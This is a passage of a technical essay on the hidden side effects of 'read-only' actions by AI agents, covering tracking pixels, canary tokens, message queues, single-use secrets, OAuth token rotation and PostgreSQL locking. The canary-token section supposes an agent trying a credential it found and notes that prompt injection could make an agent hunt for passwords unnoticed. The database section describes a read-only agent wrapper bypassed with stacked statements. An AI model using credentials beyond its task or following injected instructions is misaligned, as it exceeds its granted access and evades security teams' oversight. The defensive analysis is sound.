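Marking a message as read can also notify its sender. Email senders can request a read receipt, and many mail programs ask the recipient before sending one. The test version of Microsoft Graph has a request for marking a whole folder as read, with an option to suppress read receipts. An agent that marked a folder as read without this option might notify every sender who had asked for a receipt. Chat apps often send receipts automatically when someone opens a conversation. Graph has a separate request for marking a chat as read, but an agent that operates the ordinary app has to open a conversation to read it.

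### Tracking pixels

A sender who wants to know about every recipient, including those who would refuse a receipt, can use a tracking pixel. This is a tiny image that the email does not contain but loads from a server. It works as follows:

1. The sender gives each recipient's copy a different image address, such as /open.gif?id=ana-318.
2. Ana opens the email, and the mail program requests the image in order to display it.
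3. The server looks up "ana-318" and records that Ana's copy has been opened.

The request also reveals when it was made, which program made it and the approximate location of the IP address, according to SendGrid's *Understanding Apple Mail Privacy Protection and Open Events*. If the program sends cookies with the request, the email's sender may be able to link the email to the recipient's browsing, as *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, explains.

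An agent that receives only the text of a message doesn't trigger the pixel. An agent that reads webmail in a browser may do so, as may a program that displays the agent's output and loads any images in it. ni-c's server disables image links for this reason. The effect on the sender and the effect on the owner's mailbox are therefore independent:

| How the agent reads the email | Owner's unread mark | What a pixel tells the sender |
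|---|---|---|
| IMAP with BODY[], text only | removed | nothing |
| IMAP with BODY.PEEK[], text only | kept | nothing |
| IMAP with BODY.PEEK[], images displayed | kept | someone opened the email |
| Webmail in a browser, images displayed | removed | someone opened the email |

*Agentic Email*, an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a safeguard in which an agent has read-only access to mail and no internet connection. Only the second restriction stops a tracking pixel from loading.

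Proton's *Spam Watch 2025* (2025) has the most recent figures on how common pixels are. Proton subscribed a test inbox to the marketing emails of 50 large US retailers and recorded everything they sent from November 4 to December 1, 2025. Forty retailers put trackers in every email, four put them in some emails, and six didn't use them. The home furnishings chain CB2 averaged 13 trackers per email and 2.11 emails a day. An agent that opened four weeks of CB2's emails with images on would make about 770 tracking requests.

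Proton sells an email service that blocks trackers, and it used its own software to detect them. The sample also covers only large retailers in their busiest season, so it provides little evidence about mail from banks, employers or friends. Two academic studies, both several years old, used broader samples. *Robust identification of email tracking* (2018) analyzed 30,756 marketing emails from 300 companies over 20 months, and Hu, Peng and Wang collected 2.3 million emails from 210,000 domains through disposable addresses.

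Senders use recorded opens for more than counting readers, according to CNIL's *On Tracking Pixels in Emails* (2026), a recommendation by the French data protection authority. Some remove people who never open anything from a mailing list, so an owner who reads only an agent's text summaries could stop receiving a newsletter. Others check that an email containing a login code was opened on a device known to belong to the user, so an agent that opened it from a cloud server might look like an intruder. CNIL allows both uses without the recipient's consent, under conditions, but requires consent for measuring how well a campaign performs. The transition period for existing mailing lists ended on July 14, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *France* (2026).

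### Apple's Mail Privacy Protection

Apple announced a defense against tracking pixels in June 2021, as MacRumors' *Apple Putting a Stop to Email Tracking Pixels With Mail Privacy Protection* (2021) reported. The Mail app downloads the tracking images in the background when a message arrives, even if the user never opens it. Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* explains that the download passes through two relays run by different organizations. One has access to the user's IP address and the other to the content, but neither has access to both.

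The sender still receives a request for the pixel but can no longer conclude much from it. Suppose 20% of recipients read a newsletter. Without the protection, the server gets a request from all of them and from 5% of the others. The probability that a person who triggered a request actually read the email is then

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 83%.

With the protection, everyone triggers a request, so the probability falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80) = 20%, which the sender knew already.

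Opening an email doesn't prove that someone read it. In the organization studied in *Towards an Effective Organization-Wide Bulk Email System* (2023), some people clicked on emails only to clear the unread mark, but the staff who sent the emails still judged them mainly by their open rate.

In *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, Cardwell disputes that the feature works as Apple describes. In tests on two iPhones, the Mail app downloaded images only when Cardwell opened a message, so the sender could still tell when the message was opened, although the relays hid the IP address. Cardwell reported this to Apple in early 2025, and Apple replied that the feature was working as expected. The tests involved one person's email account, and Cardwell suspects that IMAP may be the cause, so they don't show how many users are affected, but they are a good reason to test the feature before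 relying on it.

Blocking all remote images is more certain to work, but it leaves messages incomplete. It also avoids a small disclosure. Spammers use pixels to find active addresses, and automatically downloading images in the background may confirm that an address works.

### View lists, access times and audit logs

Documents and profiles can also record their readers. Google Docs can show a document's editors which colleagues have viewed it and when, and LinkedIn can tell members who has looked at their profile. Both let people hide their visits if they change a setting beforehand. An agent working in the user's browser would normally appear under the user's name.

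Operating systems can record when someone last read a file. Older Unix systems wrote a new access time on every read, so searching 10,000 files meant 10,000 updates. This was slow, so since 2009 Linux has by default updated the access time only if the file has changed since the last recorded read or if that record is more than a day old. Microsoft turned the updates off by default in Windows Vista.

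Linux developers kept some access-time updates because a few programs need them. The mail program Mutt, for example, can compare a mailbox file's access time with its modification time to check for new mail. If an agent searches that file, Mutt may treat the new messages as already seen. An agent that explores a computer after a break-in can also overwrite the access times that would have shown which files the intruder opened. Forensic investigators usually work on a copy for this reason.

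Cloud services keep audit logs, which record who made each request, when and from which address. Amazon's log, CloudTrail, also records whether a request was read-only. By default it includes requests such as listing a customer's storage areas but not reads of the individual files in them, which customers can pay to log.

Such logs can be the only evidence of a theft. In 2023 a US government agency discovered that intruders were reading its email on Microsoft's servers because a log of mail access showed an unfamiliar program. The intruders were copying messages without changing them, so checking the mailboxes for changes would not have exposed the theft. An agent that reads thousands of messages a day makes this kind of log longer and makes an intruder harder to spot, unless the agent has its own account that investigators can filter out.

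### Canary tokens

A canary token is a decoy file or credential that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any use suggests an intruder. A decoy document can work like a tracking pixel, loading an image from a server when someone opens it in a word processor. A decoy password or access key raises the alarm only when someone tries it, so just reading it has no effect.

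Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a backup fails. The agent finds a file called "old-backup-keys" and uses the Amazon key in it to ask Amazon which account the key belongs to. The request changes nothing, so a preview would class it as a read. But the key is a decoy, and using it sends the company's security team an alert with the time and the agent's IP address. The team may then disconnect the developer's machine.

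An agent should not try credentials it merely happens to find, even if they are real. This rule is better than training agents to recognize decoys, which would also help an attacker who had taken over an agent. It would also be safer for security teams to keep alerts for the agent's machine, with a note that it runs an agent, than to exempt it. Without alerts, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent search for passwords unnoticed.

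### Who learns of the read, and whether a preview can say so

A record of who has read something can protect one person and harm another. A hospital wants to know which employees have opened a patient's file, and the patient probably does too. In 2006, investigators working for Hewlett-Packard sent a reporter an email with a hidden tracker, hoping the reporter would forward it to a source inside the company. Such a tracker works just as well when a source asks an agent to summarize the email, provided the agent's software loads the tracker.

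Previews can miss side effects that matter in a negotiation. Suppose a couple trying to buy a house asks an AI agent to review the seller's latest offer and draft a reply. The agent opens the offer in webmail three times late on a Sunday night, and a tracking pixel in the email can show the seller when and how often it was opened.

P = {draft reply saved}

A = {draft reply saved, offer marked as read, three late-night opens recorded by the seller}

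The seller's server records each time the buyers open the offer, so the seller may guess that they are keen and hold out for a higher price. Deleting the draft or marking the offer as unread doesn't erase that record. A preview might catch the changed flag in the buyers' mailbox, but it has no access to the seller's server.

A preview could list who would learn that something was read. An email contains the addresses of its images and any request for a read receipt, so software can fetch the text without the images and then warn that displaying them would contact the server that hosts them. This is harder with a shared document, because a reader often can't tell whether its owner sees a list of viewers. A preview can't identify canary tokens, because their owners make them look like ordinary files and keys.

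## Resources that a read uses up

Opening an email may alert its sender, but the email stays in the mailbox. Other resources are consume-on-read, meaning that reading them removes, hides or invalidates them, as when email scanners use up one-time login links.

Developers can fix a wiki that mistakenly deletes pages in response to a GET, but they sometimes make reads destructive on purpose, usually because only one reader should get the resource. A job queue gives each job to one worker so that two workers don't ship the same order. A one-time secret limits how many people can see a password, and a login token that stops working after use is less useful to a thief who copies it.

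### How looking at a queue can divert its messages

A message queue holds messages describing jobs until programs called workers collect them. In Amazon's Simple Queue Service (SQS), a worker can collect up to ten messages with one ReceiveMessage request. According to Amazon's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, the messages stay in the queue, but SQS hides them from other workers for a set time, 30 seconds by default and 12 hours at most. The worker does each job, then deletes its message with a second request. If the worker crashes before deleting a message, the message reappears when the time is up and another worker can try the job.

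Some messages make every worker fail. AWS introduced dead-letter queues in 2014 to stop these messages from blocking the queue. SQS counts how many times workers have received each message and moves those received too many times to a separate queue, where developers can examine them. According to AWS's *Why are my Amazon SQS messages unexpectedly sent to a DLQ?*, this happens when the count exceeds a limit, which is 10 by default. AWS's *ReceiveMessage* explains that a receive counts as failed if the reader neither deletes the message nor extends its visibility timeout. An agent that only reads a message has no reason to do either, so each read counts as a failure.

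Suppose a shop's queue contains four orders and has a limit of 3. The workers have been down since a software update, and the owner asks an agent why nothing is shipping. The agent checks the queue every five minutes, gets all four orders each time and deletes none.

| Time | Request | Receive count of each order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | agent's first look | 1 | SQS hides the orders for 30 seconds |
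| 12:05 | agent's second look | 2 | the same |
| 12:10 | agent's third look | 3 | the same |
| 12:15 | agent's fourth look | over the limit | SQS moves the orders to the dead-letter queue |

The agent then proposes restarting the workers, and the owner approves.

P = {workers restarted, four orders shipped}

A = {workers restarted, four orders moved to the dead-letter queue}

No worker ever tried to process these orders. They would have been diverted even if the agent had stopped after its third look, because the first worker to request them after the restart would have pushed the count over the limit. With the default limit of 10, an agent that checked once a minute would divert the orders in ten minutes.

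Somebody can move the orders back, but may not have long to do so. In a standard queue, moving a message to a dead-letter queue doesn't reset its age, which SQS counts from when the message was first sent. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* gives the example of a message that spends one day in the original queue and then moves to a dead-letter queue that keeps messages for four days. SQS deletes the message after three days in the dead-letter queue.

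People can cause the same problem by viewing messages in AWS's web console. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon SQS dead-letter queue and DLQ redrive issues* warns that viewing a message there counts toward the limit, and suggests raising the limit or not viewing messages in the console.

Even one read can delay work. While SQS hides a message, no worker can process it, and in a queue that preserves order, later messages in the same group have to wait too. An agent can release a message early by setting its remaining hidden time to zero, but the read still adds to the message's receive count. A read may also miss messages because SQS checks only a sample of its servers by default. A request to a nearly empty queue may therefore return nothing, and AWS advises repeating it. An agent that follows this advice may raise the receive counts of any messages it gets.

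### RabbitMQ, Kafka and true peeks

RabbitMQ, another widely used queue system, lets the reader choose when a message counts as delivered. RabbitMQ's *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms* describes two modes:

- With automatic acknowledgement, RabbitMQ treats a message as delivered as soon as it has sent it. If the connection drops on the way, the message is lost.
- With manual acknowledgement, RabbitMQ keeps the message until the reader confirms that it has dealt with it. If the reader disconnects without confirming, RabbitMQ puts the message back, in its original position if possible, and flags it as redelivered the next time.

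An agent that read the shop's orders in automatic mode would remove them from the queue, but in manual mode it could disconnect and leave the queue almost unchanged.

Apache Kafka keeps messages in a log for a set period, whether or not anyone has read them. It stores a position in the log for each group of readers, and by default the reading software saves this position every few seconds. An agent that reads under its own group name doesn't affect the workers. But if it uses the group name from the workers' configuration, Kafka may assign it some of their messages and save a position past them. The workers would then skip those messages, even though none of them had processed them, until someone moved the position back.

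A true peek returns messages without hiding them or raising their count. Microsoft's Azure Queue Storage offers both a peek and an ordinary read, which hides the messages and raises their count. Both are GET requests to the same address, and only the peek adds "peekonly=true", so an agent that sorts calls by HTTP method would misclassify the ordinary read as safe. RabbitMQ's web interface avoids this problem by requiring a POST to fetch messages. RabbitMQ's *HTTP API Reference* explains that the request is "not an HTTP GET as it will alter the state of the queue". A parameter in the request determines whether RabbitMQ puts the messages back or marks them for deletion.

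| How the agent looks at the queue | What the workers find afterward |
|---|---|
| SQS receive without deletion | the messages return after the hidden time with a higher count |
| RabbitMQ, automatic acknowledgement | the messages are gone |
| RabbitMQ, manual acknowledgement, then disconnecting | the messages are back, flagged as redelivered |
| Kafka, under the agent's own group name | no change |
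| Kafka, under the workers' group name | they may skip messages |
| Azure Queue Storage, peek | no change |

Some database and hardware reads also remove data. In the database Redis, the GETDEL command returns a value and deletes it. In many serial port chips, reading one register removes a byte from the chip's buffer, and reading another clears the error flags. A debugger that displays those registers can therefore take data from the program being debugged. GETDEL's name indicates the deletion, but the register read looks like any other read from memory.

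### Secrets that work once

Self-destructing note services such as Privnote delete a message once someone has opened it. HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and keys for companies, can do something similar for machines. HashiCorp's *Response wrapping* describes the process:

1. A trusted program asks Vault for a secret and requests wrapping.
2. Vault stores the secret separately and returns a single-use token.
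3. The program passes the token to the machine that needs the secret, possibly through several other systems. Their logs may record the token, but not the secret.
4. The machine "unwraps" the token, which returns the secret and uses up the token.

Wrapping also helps detect theft. If an intruder unwraps the token first, the machine's own attempt fails, and HashiCorp advises investigating any such failure immediately.

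Suppose an agent planning a web server installation unwraps a single-use token to check that it contains the right certificate. The server's own attempt to unwrap the token will then fail, and the security team will start looking for an intruder. The alarm is partly correct, since the agent did read a secret meant for the server, and a copy may remain in the agent's conversation log.

A Vault lookup is a safer check because it returns the token's creation time, lifetime and original request path without using up the token. HashiCorp recommends a lookup before every unwrapping, because an intruder could unwrap a secret, read it and wrap it again in a new token. The new token would probably show a different path. The agent could use a lookup to confirm that the token was still valid and came from the part of Vault that issues certificates, but not that the certificate was the right one.

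### Login tokens that change with each use

An agent can also unintentionally use up a credential while reading something else. Many services rely on OAuth, a standard for giving programs access to a user's account. The program sends a short-lived access token with each request. When that token expires, the program exchanges a longer-lived refresh token for a new access token. Under refresh token rotation, the server also issues a new refresh token at each exchange and invalidates the old one. If an agent lists a user's calendar just after the access token expires, its software replaces both tokens before it gets the list.

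Auth0's *Refresh Token Rotation* shows how this limits theft:

1. A thief copies refresh token 1.
2. The legitimate program exchanges token 1 for token 2.
3. The thief tries to use token 1. Auth0 refuses and also invalidates token 2.
4. When the legitimate program next needs an access token, token 2 fails and the user has to log in again.

The server invalidates token 2 because it can't tell which party is the thief. The IETF's January 2025 security guidance for OAuth allows rotation despite this drawback. For programs that can't keep their own credentials secret, such as many mobile apps, it requires either rotation or tokens that work only for one copy of the program.

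A harmless second request with the same refresh token looks the same as a thief's. OpenAI's coding agent Codex keeps its login tokens in a file and refreshes them during an ordinary run if the last refresh was more than about eight days ago. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* tells users not to share a copy of this file between machines or simultaneous jobs. Users had trouble even on one machine. In February 2026, *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server*, a change to Codex's code, responded to continued reports of an error message that a refresh token "was already used". In one scenario, two copies of Codex held the same tokens in memory. The first refreshed its login but didn't save the new tokens because the user had since switched accounts. The second then failed when it tried the old refresh token.

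Rotation also makes it risky to run a preview in a temporary copy of the environment. If Codex refreshes its login in the copy and the user then discards it, the new tokens are lost and the original file contains a token that has already been used. OpenAI therefore tells people who run Codex on temporary machines to save the updated file after each run.

### Why a lost answer is the hardest case

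If a request that uses up what it reads gets no response, the program can't determine whether the request took effect, as with an unanswered POST. If the request never reached the server, the resource is intact and repeating the request will work. If the server used up the resource but the response never reached the program, the resource is lost.

Unwrapping a Vault token is idempotent, but a second attempt can't return the secret. A lookup would show that the token no longer works, but a program would need Vault's audit log to find out whether its own request or an intruder's had used it up.

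Repeating a request can make matters worse when it uses a refresh token. Suppose a program sends token R1 and the server replaces it with R2, but the response containing R2 is lost. The program has only R1, so it sends that again, and a strict server treats this as theft and ends the session. Craig (2020), in *Implementation questions around refresh token rotation*, recommends that the server keep accepting the old token until it receives the new one, but concedes that this usually leaves two valid refresh tokens at any time.

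Other designs allow reuse only for a short period. Attesto, a programming library, gives a program ten seconds to repeat the exchange and returns the same new token. Auth0 lets its customers set the period, but Auth0's *Failed Token Exchange Occurs When Reusing an Older Refresh Token* explains that only the most recently replaced token qualifies. Aaron Parecki, who started the discussion that Craig joined, worried that attacks within such a period would be hard to detect. Craig objected that a background task may ignore one failure and not try again for hours, by which time the period is over. A period long enough for such tasks would also give thieves more time to use a stolen token.

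Queues can more safely deliver the same item twice, because doing a job twice is often less serious than exposing a secret. SQS's order-preserving queues let a program attach an identifier to its request. If the response is lost, the program can repeat the request with the same identifier within five minutes and get the same messages, even though SQS is still hiding them, provided nobody has since deleted them or changed how long they stay hidden. Without an identifier, the program has to wait for the messages to reappear. RabbitMQ's manual mode also returns messages to the queue after a lost connection, but a worker may have finished a job just before the connection dropped. RabbitMQ's documentation therefore tells developers to write workers that can safely handle the same message twice.

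### What a preview can do instead

A preview can often avoid the destructive read, though it loses some accuracy.

| Substitute | What the preview learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Peek | the contents | a worker may take the message before the user approves the plan |
| Metadata | the number of messages, or a secret's origin and lifetime | the contents |
| Copy | the contents when someone made the copy | later changes |

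The agent could have checked the shop's queue using metadata alone, without receiving any orders. SQS provides approximate counts of the messages that are waiting and of those hidden because a worker has received them. If repeated checks had shown four waiting and none hidden, that would have suggested that the workers were down. RabbitMQ provides similar figures in response to a GET request.

If the agent needs a message's contents, a peek is usually the best choice where the system offers one. But a peek doesn't reserve the message, so a worker may ship the first order in the queue before the agent can cancel it. Developers can also copy each new message to a second queue for inspection, but that queue won't include messages sent before they set it up. Copying doesn't work for single-use tokens, because using one copy invalidates them all.

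Sometimes the agent has to perform the real read, for example to test whether a wrapped password works. The preview should list that read as a write, and the agent should ask for approval before performing it. The user would have to approve the plan in two stages, because the agent can't work out the remaining steps until it has seen the secret.

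## Database queries that block, overload or change production systems

A query that only reads a database usually leaves the data unchanged, but it needs locks, memory and disk space while it runs. In a production database, the one behind a live service, other users need these too, so an agent can take a website down without changing any records.

PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, is a good example because its documentation describes these effects in detail. Programs send it commands in a language called SQL. SELECT retrieves rows, DELETE removes them, and ALTER TABLE changes a table's structure, for instance by adding a column. A transaction is a group of commands that the database either completes or cancels as a whole.

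### How one SELECT can block another

PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* lists eight kinds of table lock. SELECT takes the weakest, ACCESS SHARE, which keeps anyone from dropping or restructuring the table during the read. Many sessions can hold this lock at once while others add and change rows. It conflicts only with the strongest lock, ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, which many forms of ALTER TABLE take.

A SELECT can indirectly block other queries because lock requests queue. Xata's *Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue* explains that if an ALTER TABLE has to wait for a SELECT to finish, every later command on that table, including other SELECTs, has to wait behind the ALTER TABLE.

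Suppose a shop asks an agent which old orders it could delete. The agent's query searches the whole orders table and takes ten minutes.

| Time | Session 1: the agent | Session 2: a developer | Session 3: the shop's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | starts a SELECT and gets ACCESS SHARE | | |
| 12:02:00 | still reading | runs ALTER TABLE, which needs ACCESS EXCLUSIVE and waits for session 1 | |
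| 12:02:01 | still reading | waiting | runs a SELECT for one customer's order, which waits behind session 2 |
| 12:10:00 | finishes and releases its lock | gets its lock and adds the column | waiting |
| 12:10:01 | | finished | gets the order |

The website's query would normally take a few milliseconds, but it waits eight minutes, and so does every other query on the table. The agent's lock and the website's lock are compatible, so both queries would have run at the same time if the developer had not changed the table in between. A preview can hardly predict this effect, because it depends on what someone else does while the agent is reading.

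A session normally keeps its lock until the transaction ends, even if the query finished long before. An agent that opens a transaction, runs a quick SELECT and then asks the user to approve its plan still holds the lock while it waits for the answer. PostgreSQL's developers advise against holding a transaction open while waiting for user input.

### Two outages caused by the lock queue

*PostgreSQL and the Lock Queue* (Ringwelski and Hickman, 2017) describes a one-minute outage at the job site Handshake. Engineers were adding a table that referred to the site's users table. The new table was empty, so the change should have been almost instant, but it needed an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock on the users table and had to wait for a long query that was still reading it for one of the site's mailings. All other reads of the users table queued behind the change until the engineers aborted it.

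A longer outage began with a backup, which is also a read. A developer named David gives the times:

- 7:28: A scheduled backup starts.
- 8:00: A routine ALTER TABLE on the articles table waits for the backup's lock, and requests for articles queue behind it.
- 8:04: David stops the program that sent the ALTER TABLE, but its connection to the database stays open.
- 8:06: The queue reaches 450 lock requests, and the database has no connections left for ordinary users.
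- 8:25: David cancels the backup, and the database starts answering again.

For most of the 25 minutes, David couldn't log in to cancel the ALTER TABLE, because logging in also required a free connection. This matters for people who use agents, too, because closing an agent's window may not cancel a query the agent has already sent.

### Long transactions and old row versions

When a program updates a row, PostgreSQL writes a new version and keeps the old one for any transaction that may still need it. A background process called autovacuum later removes old versions that no transaction needs.

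Each query reads from a snapshot, a fixed view of the database at one moment. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, each command in a transaction normally takes a new snapshot, but a transaction set to REPEATABLE READ keeps the same one throughout. An agent might choose that setting so that the figures from several queries agree. Autovacuum then can't remove any row version that the snapshot still covers, even in tables the agent never reads.

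Suppose the shop has 10,000 products and updates each one's stock level once a minute. If the agent keeps its snapshot for two hours, each product accumulates 120 old versions, for a total of 1.2 million. They take up disk space, and other queries may have to read past them to find the current stock.

Autovacuum can clear the old row versions once the transaction ends, but the table may keep the extra disk space. PostgreSQL 19, released on November 19, adds a command, REPACK, that reclaims this space and can do so without blocking reads and writes (PostgreSQL, 2026).

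### Queries that fill the disk or overload the server

A query can also do damage by itself. PostgreSQL writes temporary files to disk when a sort or a count exceeds its memory limit.

MIT Open Learning's *20260324 mitlearn outage* (2026) reports that such files filled a server's storage, leaving learn.mit.edu down or unreliable from 2:54 p.m. until 6:24 p.m. Engineers had changed a query to make slow pages faster by having the database count how often people had viewed each learning resource. One engineer thought that the site's web framework had greatly increased the database's work by running the whole query again inside another count to find the total number of results.

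The team's two most senior engineers had reviewed the change, and it had worked on a test system with less data. Storing the view count in advance fixed the problem, cutting response times from 13–15 seconds to 150–200 milliseconds. Retrieving the same information can therefore be dangerous or trivial depending on how a program does it, and testing on a small copy may not reveal the difference.

Overloaded databases have caused several incidents at OpenAI. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes the usual pattern: a surge of work slows the database, requests time out, and programs retry them, which adds to the load. Surges in the use of one query that joined 12 tables caused serious incidents. An agent that reruns a query after it times out would add to the load in the same way.

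### SELECTs that write

A SELECT statement can call functions that have side effects. Engineers at MIT ended the outage with a SELECT that called pg_terminate_backend on every query that had been running for more than ten minutes, which killed those queries. A filter that allows any command beginning with SELECT would have allowed this one, though the database would still have checked the user's permissions.

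Other SELECTs leave less obvious effects:

- A SELECT that calls nextval() returns the next number from a counter and advances the counter. An agent that checks the next invoice number this way leaves a gap in the invoices.
- SELECT FOR UPDATE locks the rows it returns, so other sessions can't change them until the transaction ends. PostgreSQL also marks these rows as locked on disk.
- A SELECT that calls pg_advisory_lock() takes a lock whose meaning the application defines. PostgreSQL's developers warn that a query limited to 100 rows may lock more than 100, because the database may call the function before it applies the limit. The application doesn't know about the extra locks, so they can last until the session ends.

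Even a plain SELECT can cause writes. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* describes servers that accept only read-only queries, but notes that "no part of the database is truly read-only" on them. Large sorts still create temporary files. PostgreSQL also stores "hint bits" beside rows to record whether the transaction that wrote them completed, so later queries don't have to look it up. These writes don't change the data, so a preview can reasonably omit them unless the temporary files are large enough to fill the disk.

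### EXPLAIN predicts, but EXPLAIN ANALYZE acts

PostgreSQL users can preview a command by putting EXPLAIN before it. According to the documentation page *EXPLAIN*, this shows the steps the database would take and their estimated cost, without executing the command. In one example, reading a table of 10,000 rows has an estimated cost of 155. The units are arbitrary, but by convention one unit is the cost of fetching a page of data from disk. The estimates can be wrong because they rely on random samples of the data.

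EXPLAIN ANALYZE adds the actual times and row counts, which PostgreSQL can obtain only by running the command. It discards the rows a SELECT finds, but any other effects of the query still happen, and a DELETE still deletes rows.

| Command for old orders | What the agent learns | Old orders afterward |
|---|---|---|
| EXPLAIN DELETE | the plan and its estimated cost | still there |
| EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE | the plan, with actual times and row counts | deleted |
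| BEGIN, then EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE, then ROLLBACK | the plan, with actual times and row counts | still there |

An agent that runs EXPLAIN ANALYZE to tell the shop's owner how long the deletion would take could delete the orders before the owner approves. A safety filter that treats every EXPLAIN as a read would not prevent this.

PostgreSQL's developers recommend the third version, which rolls back the transaction after the test. This protects the orders, but other sessions must wait until the rollback to change them. The rollback also doesn't return numbers taken with nextval() or release session-level advisory locks.

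PostgreSQL's developers have discussed making EXPLAIN ANALYZE roll back changes automatically. In the thread *Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, Robert Haas objected that each use would consume a transaction number. PostgreSQL has a limited range of these numbers and must do maintenance before it can reuse them, so frequent previews would make that maintenance necessary sooner. Tom Lane replied that an option would only automate what people already did by hand.

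### What a READ ONLY transaction allows

When a program declares a transaction READ ONLY, PostgreSQL refuses most commands that change data. But the PostgreSQL documentation calls this a "high-level notion of read-only", and the transaction can still affect other users.

| The database refuses | The database still allows |
|---|---|
| INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and MERGE on ordinary tables | the same commands on temporary tables that already exist |
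| CREATE, ALTER, DROP and TRUNCATE | LOCK TABLE, even with ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, if the user has permission |
| GRANT and REVOKE, which change permissions | NOTIFY, which sends a message to other programs |
| EXPLAIN ANALYZE of a command it would refuse | EXPLAIN ANALYZE of a slow SELECT |
| | changes to another database through an extension called dblink |

READ ONLY mode would not have prevented the shop's outage, because the agent ran only an ordinary SELECT. A NOTIFY may also lead to further changes if a program that receives the message updates something in response.

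An administrator can make READ ONLY the default for an agent's sessions, but a session can override the default for any transaction. At least one read-only wrapper for AI agents has failed because it accepted several statements at once, so a request could end the read-only transaction and then write. Read-only mode guards well against mistakes, but it shouldn't be the only barrier against an agent following an attacker's instructions. Restricting the agent's account to SELECT on certain tables is a stronger barrier against changes, though it does no more than read-only mode to prevent blocked tables or heavy queries.

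### How agents query databases, and what it costs

None of the outages above involved an AI agent, but agents query databases differently from people, in ways that could make such problems more common.

In *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues recorded 44 attempts by o3, an OpenAI model, at tasks that required combining data from two databases. The agent ran an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt:

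| Purpose of the query | Average per attempt |
|---|---|
| Exploring tables | 3.44 |
| Exploring particular columns | 3.56 |
| Attempting part of the answer | 4.28 |
| Attempting the whole answer | 1.26 |

Only about one query in ten was an attempt at the whole answer. The rest were the kind of reading an agent does while planning. Telling the agent in advance where to find relevant information reduced the total to 10.38 queries.

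In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had models make 50 independent attempts at each question. Often fewer than 10–20% of the steps in the resulting queries were distinct, so the database repeated much of its work. But more attempts raised the success rate, which gives developers a reason to accept the waste.

These tests used older models on test databases, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents in production. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) adds that databases are poorly suited to this kind of exploration. They are mostly built for either long analytical queries or frequent routine ones, while an agent sends many small queries that each touch different tables, which makes resource use hard to predict. A tool's description may also leave out the load it creates. Shi and colleagues give the example of a file search that first builds an index of the entire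 disk.

Some cloud databases charge for the amount of data each query scans, so exploration also costs money. Suppose, for illustration, that such a service charges $6 per terabyte and the shop's order history takes up 3 terabytes. A query that scans the whole history costs $18. If an agent needs six such queries to reach an answer, one attempt costs 6 × $18 = $108, and 50 independent attempts cost $5,400. The shop would have to pay even if it rejected the agent's plan.

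Liu and colleagues propose that the database return an estimate of the work involved before it runs a resource-intensive query, so the agent can narrow the question, for example to California instead of the whole United States. Software could also refuse any query whose estimate exceeds a limit. EXPLAIN can supply this estimate in PostgreSQL, but it doesn't include time waiting for locks or the effect of leaving a transaction open.

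### Timeouts

Timeouts limit the damage when an estimate is wrong. PostgreSQL has several, and they protect against different things.

| Setting | What it limits | Effect in the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| statement_timeout of 30 seconds for the agent | the length of each command | the agent's query stops at 12:00:30, before the developer's change |
| lock_timeout of 2 seconds for the developer | the wait for each lock | ALTER TABLE gives up at 12:02:02, so the website waits one second |
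| idle_in_transaction_session_timeout | each pause between commands in a transaction | no effect on a running query, but it ends a transaction left open while the owner considers the plan |
| transaction_timeout | the whole transaction | it stops the agent's query if the limit is under ten minutes |
| temp_file_limit | the disk space that one session's temporary files occupy | no effect on the locks, but it can stop a query from filling the disk |

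The limit on pauses applies to each pause separately. As *all your gucs in a row idle in transaction session timeout* points out, a transaction that runs a command every four minutes never reaches a five-minute limit, however long it stays open. The limit on the whole transaction can end such a transaction, but it exists only in PostgreSQL 17 and later.

Administrators have to choose these limits themselves. Microsoft's *Client Connection Defaults / Statement Behavior*, which covers its hosted version of PostgreSQL, lists the default limit on pauses as 0, meaning no limit. *Important (but not required) parameters to include when connecting to Postgres* calls that default "dangerous". An agent that writes its own SQL can normally change its session's statement timeout, so the agent's software should enforce a limit too.

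A short lock timeout for schema changes helps even if nobody controls the read queries. The developer has to be ready to retry, as CERN's *Anatomy of Table Level Locks in PostgreSQL* notes, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with the website going down. According to Zhang, OpenAI gives schema changes a strict five-second limit.

### Reading from a replica

An agent can also read from a replica, a second server that continually copies changes from the primary one. Queries on the replica don't take locks on the primary, so a shop website that read from the primary would have kept working. The replica's data may be slightly out of date, though, so the agent should check the orders again before deleting anything.

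Long queries can still conflict with replication. When the developer's ALTER TABLE reaches the replica at 12:02, the replica can't apply it while the agent is reading the table. According to interdb.jp's *How to Conduct Streaming Replication*, PostgreSQL waits 30 seconds by default. It then cancels the agent's query, which has been running for two and a half minutes. If the replica was already behind, it may cancel the query sooner, because the 30 seconds start when the replica receives the change.

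An administrator could allow a longer delay so the agent's query can finish. But the replica has to apply changes in order, so everyone who reads from it would see the shop as it was at 12:02 until the agent finished at 12:10.

The most common conflicts arise when the primary removes old row versions that a query on the replica still needs. The hot_standby_feedback setting prevents most of these by sending the primary information about which versions to keep. The old versions then accumulate on the primary, as they would if the agent queried it directly, so a query on the replica can slow down the primary. *all your gucs in a row hot standby feedback* recommends this setting if the replica must stay current, and a longer delay if it can fall behind.

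A replica used only by agents avoids much of this choice. It can fall behind without affecting customers, and a heavy query slows down only other agents. Zhang reports that OpenAI does something similar, sending low-priority and high-priority requests to separate servers so that a heavy low-priority query doesn't slow down high-priority requests.

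## Code that runs when a project is opened, indexed or tested

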